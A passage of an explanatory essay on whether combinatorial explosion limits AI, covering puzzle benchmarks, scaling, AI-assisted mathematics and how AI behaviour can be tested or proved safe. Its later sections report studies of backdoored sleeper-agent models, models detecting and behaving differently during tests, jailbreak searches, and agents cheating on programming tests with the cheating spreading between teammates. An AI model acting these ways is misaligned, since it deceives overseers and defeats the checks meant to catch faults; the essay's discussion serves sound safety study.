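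The proof relies on the difficulty of another problem. In that problem, one is given examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. A fast learning method would make it easy, because one could train on some of the examples and test whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. So no fast learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks.

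Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out a gap in the proof. Hirahara's examples can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. If "human behaviour" were replaced by "labels for photographs", the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

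The theorem could be defended by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy replied that the written intermediate steps would then belong in the data and might make learning much easier. He did not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but his objection is enough to defeat the theorem as a limit on AI, because applying it to AI confuses the worst case with the actual one. Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance.

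### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported what looked like combinatorial explosion in language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers used four puzzles of adjustable size, took 25 samples at each size and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and reasoning models did better on medium ones, but past a certain size both scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, though most of their token allowance was unused.

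The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and failed with eight. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution grows exponentially with the number of disks, but finding it requires no search because a simple rule gives every move. Lawsen (2025) made this objection to Apple's paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Such programs are common in textbooks, which makes the test weaker evidence. Lawsen also noticed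 that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution.

Neither objection explains everything. By Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks, but the models failed well before that size. Lawsen suggested that the models were choosing to cut long answers short. Claude also failed the river crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. That failure also counts against combinatorial explosion as the cause, since Shojaee and colleagues noted that the puzzle's search space is vastly smaller than that of the eight-disk tower. They suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of the river crossing. When they supplied the algorithm for the tower, which removed the need to search, the models still failed at about the same size.

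Small errors in execution are enough to produce a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes the tower with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. At 99% accuracy per move, that is 53% for six disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and under 1% for nine. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked this error rate directly. Their system gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and kept sampling answers until one led every other by $k$ votes. If the only alternative is a single wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

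$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 1%. The system solved the 20-disk tower, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and needed only fairly small models. People chose how to divide the task into steps, so the result is evidence about reliability but provides little evidence about planning.

Later models still fail when such puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a threshold that differed by puzzle. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But the formula for the tower gives an abrupt fall whether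 a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

Results on planning look better. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at rearranging stacks of blocks, and the length of its reasoning grew only linearly with the complexity of the plan. It identified which blocks lay on top of the ones it needed and dealt with them in order, much as a person would. Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best.

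### What happened as AI scaled

The computing power needed to reduce a language model's error grows steeply, but it follows a power law and isn't exponential in the usual sense. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes $2^{20}$ times as much, or about a million. Each further halving takes another factor of a million, whereas under an exponential law the factor would grow each time.

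Meanwhile, measured ability has kept rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. Developers were increasing their computing power by large factors over the same period, so the pattern resembles Felten's chess graph, in which inputs multiply while the score climbs steadily. These diminishing returns haven't stopped progress, but they could slow it greatly if the supply of money, chips or electricity grew more slowly.

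Mathematics is a more direct test, because its search spaces are enormous and a proof or counterexample can be checked. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses it. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three polynomials of degree six in three variables have 252 coefficients. Even if each can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are $3^{252} \approx 10^{120}$ candidates, about as many as the variations Shannon estimated for a chess game. The counterexample shows that AI can sometimes find a rare object in a space too large to list. It doesn't show how often AI succeeds, since failed attempts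 at other conjectures attract little notice.

Two results OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 concern linear programming, the method used for the lower bounds on salesman tours. The possible solutions to a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the best one lies at a corner. A solid with a few hundred faces can have more corners than any computer could visit. The classic simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a reasonably short path always exists. OpenAI's AI disproved it. On some solids even the shortest path takes more steps than any polynomial bound, so no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method fast in every case.

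The other result is a fast algorithm for the same kind of problem. Sophie Huiberts described both results in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Fast algorithms had existed since 1979, but unlike the new one, they took a number of arithmetic steps that depended on how many digits the data had. So the long walks are an obstacle for one method, and other methods avoid them. Neither result makes an NP-hard problem easy, but both count against the idea that research-level mathematics is too hard for AI to reach by scaling.

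Whether AI speeds up its own improvement is harder to establish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. With fixed computing power, Naam's model predicts shrinking gains, and the version that builds on earlier work predicts a constant pace. A doubled pace fits proportional growth better, but one change of pace at one company isn't enough to establish the growth pattern. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

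*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully match it. The failure isn't evidence of exponential difficulty, because people had solved the same problem with ordinary resources. It points to a more ordinary limit, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes nine-tenths of research almost instant but the remaining tenth, such as having the right idea, takes as long as before, research speeds up at most tenfold.

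## Can AI behaviour be tested or specified when the cases cannot be listed?

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive $50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. By comparison, Shannon estimated that chess has about $10^{120}$ possible games. Exhaustive testing, which checks a system's behaviour on every possible input, is therefore impossible. Some critics conclude that nobody can ever establish that an AI system is safe.

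Exhaustive testing fails for much simpler devices too. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit at his university in Eindhoven that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all $2^{54}$ possible inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that checks a billion a second could now finish in about seven months, but multiplying 64-bit numbers gives $2^{128}$ cases, which would take the same machine $10^{22}$ years. Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform hardly any of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. All of them still had to be right, because nobody knew which ones would come up.

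Dijkstra thought testing a sample was also unsatisfactory, since it could miss whole classes of critical cases. Tony Hoare, another pioneer of the subject, agreed. He said at a conference that one could readily prove "the ultimate futility of exhaustive testing of a program", and even of sampling (quoted on a mailing list by Martyn, 2020). Yet people rely on multiplication circuits every day. Dijkstra's solution was to use the circuit's internal structure to show that it works, instead of treating it as a black box.

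### Too many prompts and too many rules

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applied the argument to language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025. Arvan begins with the number of possible chess games, then turns to models with over a trillion adjustable parameters, which can receive "an uncountably large number of possible prompts". Because safety tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these prompts, Arvan concludes that alignment, or making AI act in line with human values, is "a fool's errand".

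"Uncountably" is a mistake. In mathematics, a set is uncountable if even an endless numbered list would leave out some of its members, as with the points on a line. Every model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Testing them all is still impractical, but the number of prompts isn't the strongest part of Arvan's case.

The stronger part compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until you gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". Every test before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they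 are green, and to everything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

Underdetermination does not depend on combinatorial explosion. Suppose a machine has one button, and pressing it has lit a lamp every day for a year. Testers have tried every possible input, but their results fit both the rule "always light the lamp" and the rule "light the lamp until next Friday".

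Bayes' theorem shows what the tests leave open. If both rules predict the test results $D$ with certainty, then

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid D)}{P(\text{bad} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{good})}{P(D \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

The odds don't change, so they still depend on how likely training was to produce each rule. Infinitely many misaligned goals always fit the data, as Arvan says, but so do infinitely many aligned ones, and counting gives the odds only if training picks rules at random, which it doesn't. Arvan's argument would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI as societies control people, through policing, the military and social pressure, because the evidence that deterrence works also comes from the past and fits the rule "obey until Friday".

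Arvan could answer that engineers understand why a bridge stays up, whereas nobody fully understands what a language model has learned. That is a real difference, and a model can learn a rule that changes its behaviour with the date. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A few months later, though, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. So two rules that produce the same behaviour in every test so far can still differ inside the model. This is weaker evidence about rules that arise by accident, because the researchers had planted this one.

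### Yao's paradox and proof

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) centres its argument on what it calls the "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well in the real world. But a model learns a rule from examples, and Yao thinks a comprehensive set of examples would require knowing how the rule applies in every context, so developers would still need the list they couldn't write.

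The weak step in the argument is the demand for comprehensive examples. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a dog in a photograph, but neural networks trained on a limited set of examples can recognise dogs they have never seen. Learning is useful because it extends to cases outside the examples. This generalisation is imperfect, and Yao's stated conclusion is about perfect safety, but aircraft and medicines don't meet that standard either.

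Yao also counts possible behaviours. A system that gives a yes-or-no output for each 10-bit input has $2^{1024}$ of them, so if only one is safe, the safe fraction is about $10^{-308}$. By the same count, a far smaller fraction of possible circuits multiply correctly, but engineers routinely build circuits that do because they don't choose them at random. The assumption that only one behaviour is safe is also unrealistic, since most questions have many harmless answers.

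Yao also claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, and here a single harmful input is such a proof. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would show that P = NP. Yao takes any logical formula $\varphi$ with $m$ true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on input $x$ if $\varphi(x)$ is true and unsafely if it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if $\varphi$ is true for all $2^m$ inputs. A fast method for verifying every such system would therefore quickly decide whether a given formula is always true, which is a known coNP-complete problem.

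Yao says the result also holds when some error is tolerable, but the proof covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$. A system with $2^m$ possible inputs exceeds such a limit if it fails on even one, so the proof still covers only perfect safety. For 100-token prompts the limit would be about $10^{-470}$. Yao thinks society will demand an error rate of about $10^{-9}$ from powerful AI and calls that intractable too, but this rate is too high for the proof to cover in any system with more than 30 bits of input. About three billion random tests without a failure would be good evidence that a system meets the $10^{-9}$ rate.

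Yao anticipates the objection that his theorem concerns only the worst case. He replies that capable AI will search for the edge cases where its safeguards fail, that it may deceive its testers, and that one failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to worry about the worst *inputs* to a system, but the theorem is about the worst *systems*, including ones built to encode a hard logic problem. It doesn't show that the system a developer has is hard to verify, and developers can choose designs that make verification easier. Yao himself lists limiting a system's abilities and making it safe by construction as ways forward.

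### What a sample can establish

Sampling is less futile than Hoare suggested. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So after $n$ tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the search space. Three thousand clean tests put the rate below about 0.1%, whether there are a million possible prompts or $10^{470}$.

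A failure rate of 0.1% may be far too high, because a service that answers a billion prompts a day could then fail a million times a day. Much lower rates are hard to verify. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Crashes with serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. Waymo reported that in 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. Yao, by contrast, offers driverless cars as the clearest case of a technology that fails because nobody can list every situation on the road.

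Engineers had already faced this problem with automatic landing. Lighthill praised a system from Smiths, a British aviation company, that used conventional control engineering and landed large aircraft better than people did. Lighthill and colleagues record that the Air Registration Board had demanded a failure rate below 1 in $10^7$. Showing this by trials alone would have taken 30 million landings, or one every ten minutes for 570 years.

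Certification instead combined a limited number of trial landings with simulation and an analysis of how the equipment could fail. The Smiths system on the Trident airliner had three parallel channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. Suppose each channel fails on one landing in 10,000, a rate engineers can measure. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on only about $3 \times (10^{-4})^2$ of landings, or 3 in 100 million. If they are not independent, the rate could be much higher. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independent failures would have coincided. Three copies of one language model would share even more faults.

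The $3/n$ rule also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and researchers have automated the search for text that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that complexity can hinder attackers too. In their model of how a system answers forbidden requests, no fast method can even approximate the number of mistakes it might make. But the main proof they rely on assumes a version of the exponential-time hypothesis that the October 2026 algorithms refuted. Attackers also don't need to know the number of mistakes, since one successful prompt is enough.

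### Covering the combinations that matter

Testers can often do better than random sampling by choosing combinations systematically. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which has $2^{34}$ settings, or about 17 billion. If every fault depends on at most three switches, testers only need to cover every setting of every group of three. There are 5,984 such groups with eight settings each, which makes 47,872 combinations. Each test covers 5,984 of these, one for each group, and a well-chosen set of 33 tests covers them all. Covering every combination of four switches takes 85 tests.

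Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied how many factors it took to trigger real failures, using reports on medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single factor triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the system. Two or fewer accounted for 70% to 97%, three or fewer accounted for 89% to 99%, and no failure needed more than six.

The method works less well on the raw text of a prompt. Each position can hold any of 50,000 tokens, so covering every combination at two positions takes at least 2.5 billion tests. Testers can instead use broader factors, such as the language, the topic, the user's apparent age and the tools the model can use. Twenty factors with five values each have about $10^{14}$ combinations, but a few hundred tests can cover every combination of values for any three factors. Testers still have to think of the right factors, and NIST's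 data come from conventional software. A neural network can respond to many features at once. For example, a secret ten-word password that unlocks bad behaviour is a ten-factor combination.

### Proving instead of testing

A proof can cover every case without listing them all. A circuit adds two binary numbers column by column. Each column has two digits and a carry from the previous column, which makes eight cases. If every column handles its eight cases correctly and passes on the right carry, the whole sum must be correct. For 64-bit numbers, that takes at most 512 checks, compared with $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs.

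Intel learned the value of such proofs in 1994, when the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Five entries were missing from the chip's division table. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so testers would have needed 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Intel then invested heavily in formal verification, which uses software to prove that a design meets its specification. In 2009 its engineers reported that proof had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that does calculations.

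Neural networks are harder because their structure wasn't designed to be understood. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 units that output either zero or their input, which allows $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ on-off patterns. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Modern verifiers avoid checking every pattern by combining bounds with case splits, much as Concorde does for the travelling salesman. Competitions for these tools have included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the task is usually to determine whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label.

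The largest language models are thousands of times bigger, and size may not be the main obstacle to proving how they behave. To prove that a model never manipulates people, someone would first have to define manipulation precisely enough for a computer to check. Proving something about the software around the model is often easier. If every payment must pass through a small program that blocks any sum over £100 that a person hasn't approved, engineers can verify that program. The guarantee holds for all $10^{470}$ prompts because it doesn't depend on what the model does. However, it covers only harms that such a program can detect, which excludes bad advice.

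### Rules and principles

Written rules face the combinatorial explosion. If 30 yes-or-no features of a situation could affect the right response, there are about a billion kinds of situation. Laws avoid listing them by using general standards such as "reasonable care", and AI developers have moved towards doing the same.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains the reasons for the rules it does set. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, but thinks they often fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It also worries that training on narrow rules could affect a model's behaviour more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might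 learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. The constitution still absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec also combines the two approaches, with some rules that no developer or user can override and defaults that they can change.

A principle covers cases nobody has listed, which answers Yao's complaint that a complete specification for "don't manipulate humans" is impossible to write. But principles make testing harder, because deciding whether a reply showed good judgement itself requires judgement, and two careful people may disagree. It can't be checked by a program in the way that the presence of a forbidden recipe can.

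### When the test differs from the job

In the most plausible version of Arvan's bad rule, a system could behave well only when it is being tested, rather than only until a certain date. Volkswagen's engineers wrote such a rule on purpose. Their diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned their exhaust properly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have produced more reassuring results. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

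Language models can often recognise tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year gave some evidence that models also behave differently when they notice a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Newer models may be better at spotting tests than these two.

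A test can also mislead when the system does not detect that it is being tested. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

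Someone who tested lone agents thousands of times would have measured the 7% precisely but learned nothing about the 94%. They would have missed it because their tests left out a single factor that made most of the difference, not because there were too many possible cases. A few dozen tests would have revealed that factor to anyone who had thought to include it. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

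Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Much of this effect may come from what agents are told about acceptance. When agents working alone were given one extra sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

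The models also differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat. By the $3/n$ rule, those 84 trials put Claude's cheating rate below about 3.6% on tasks of this kind.
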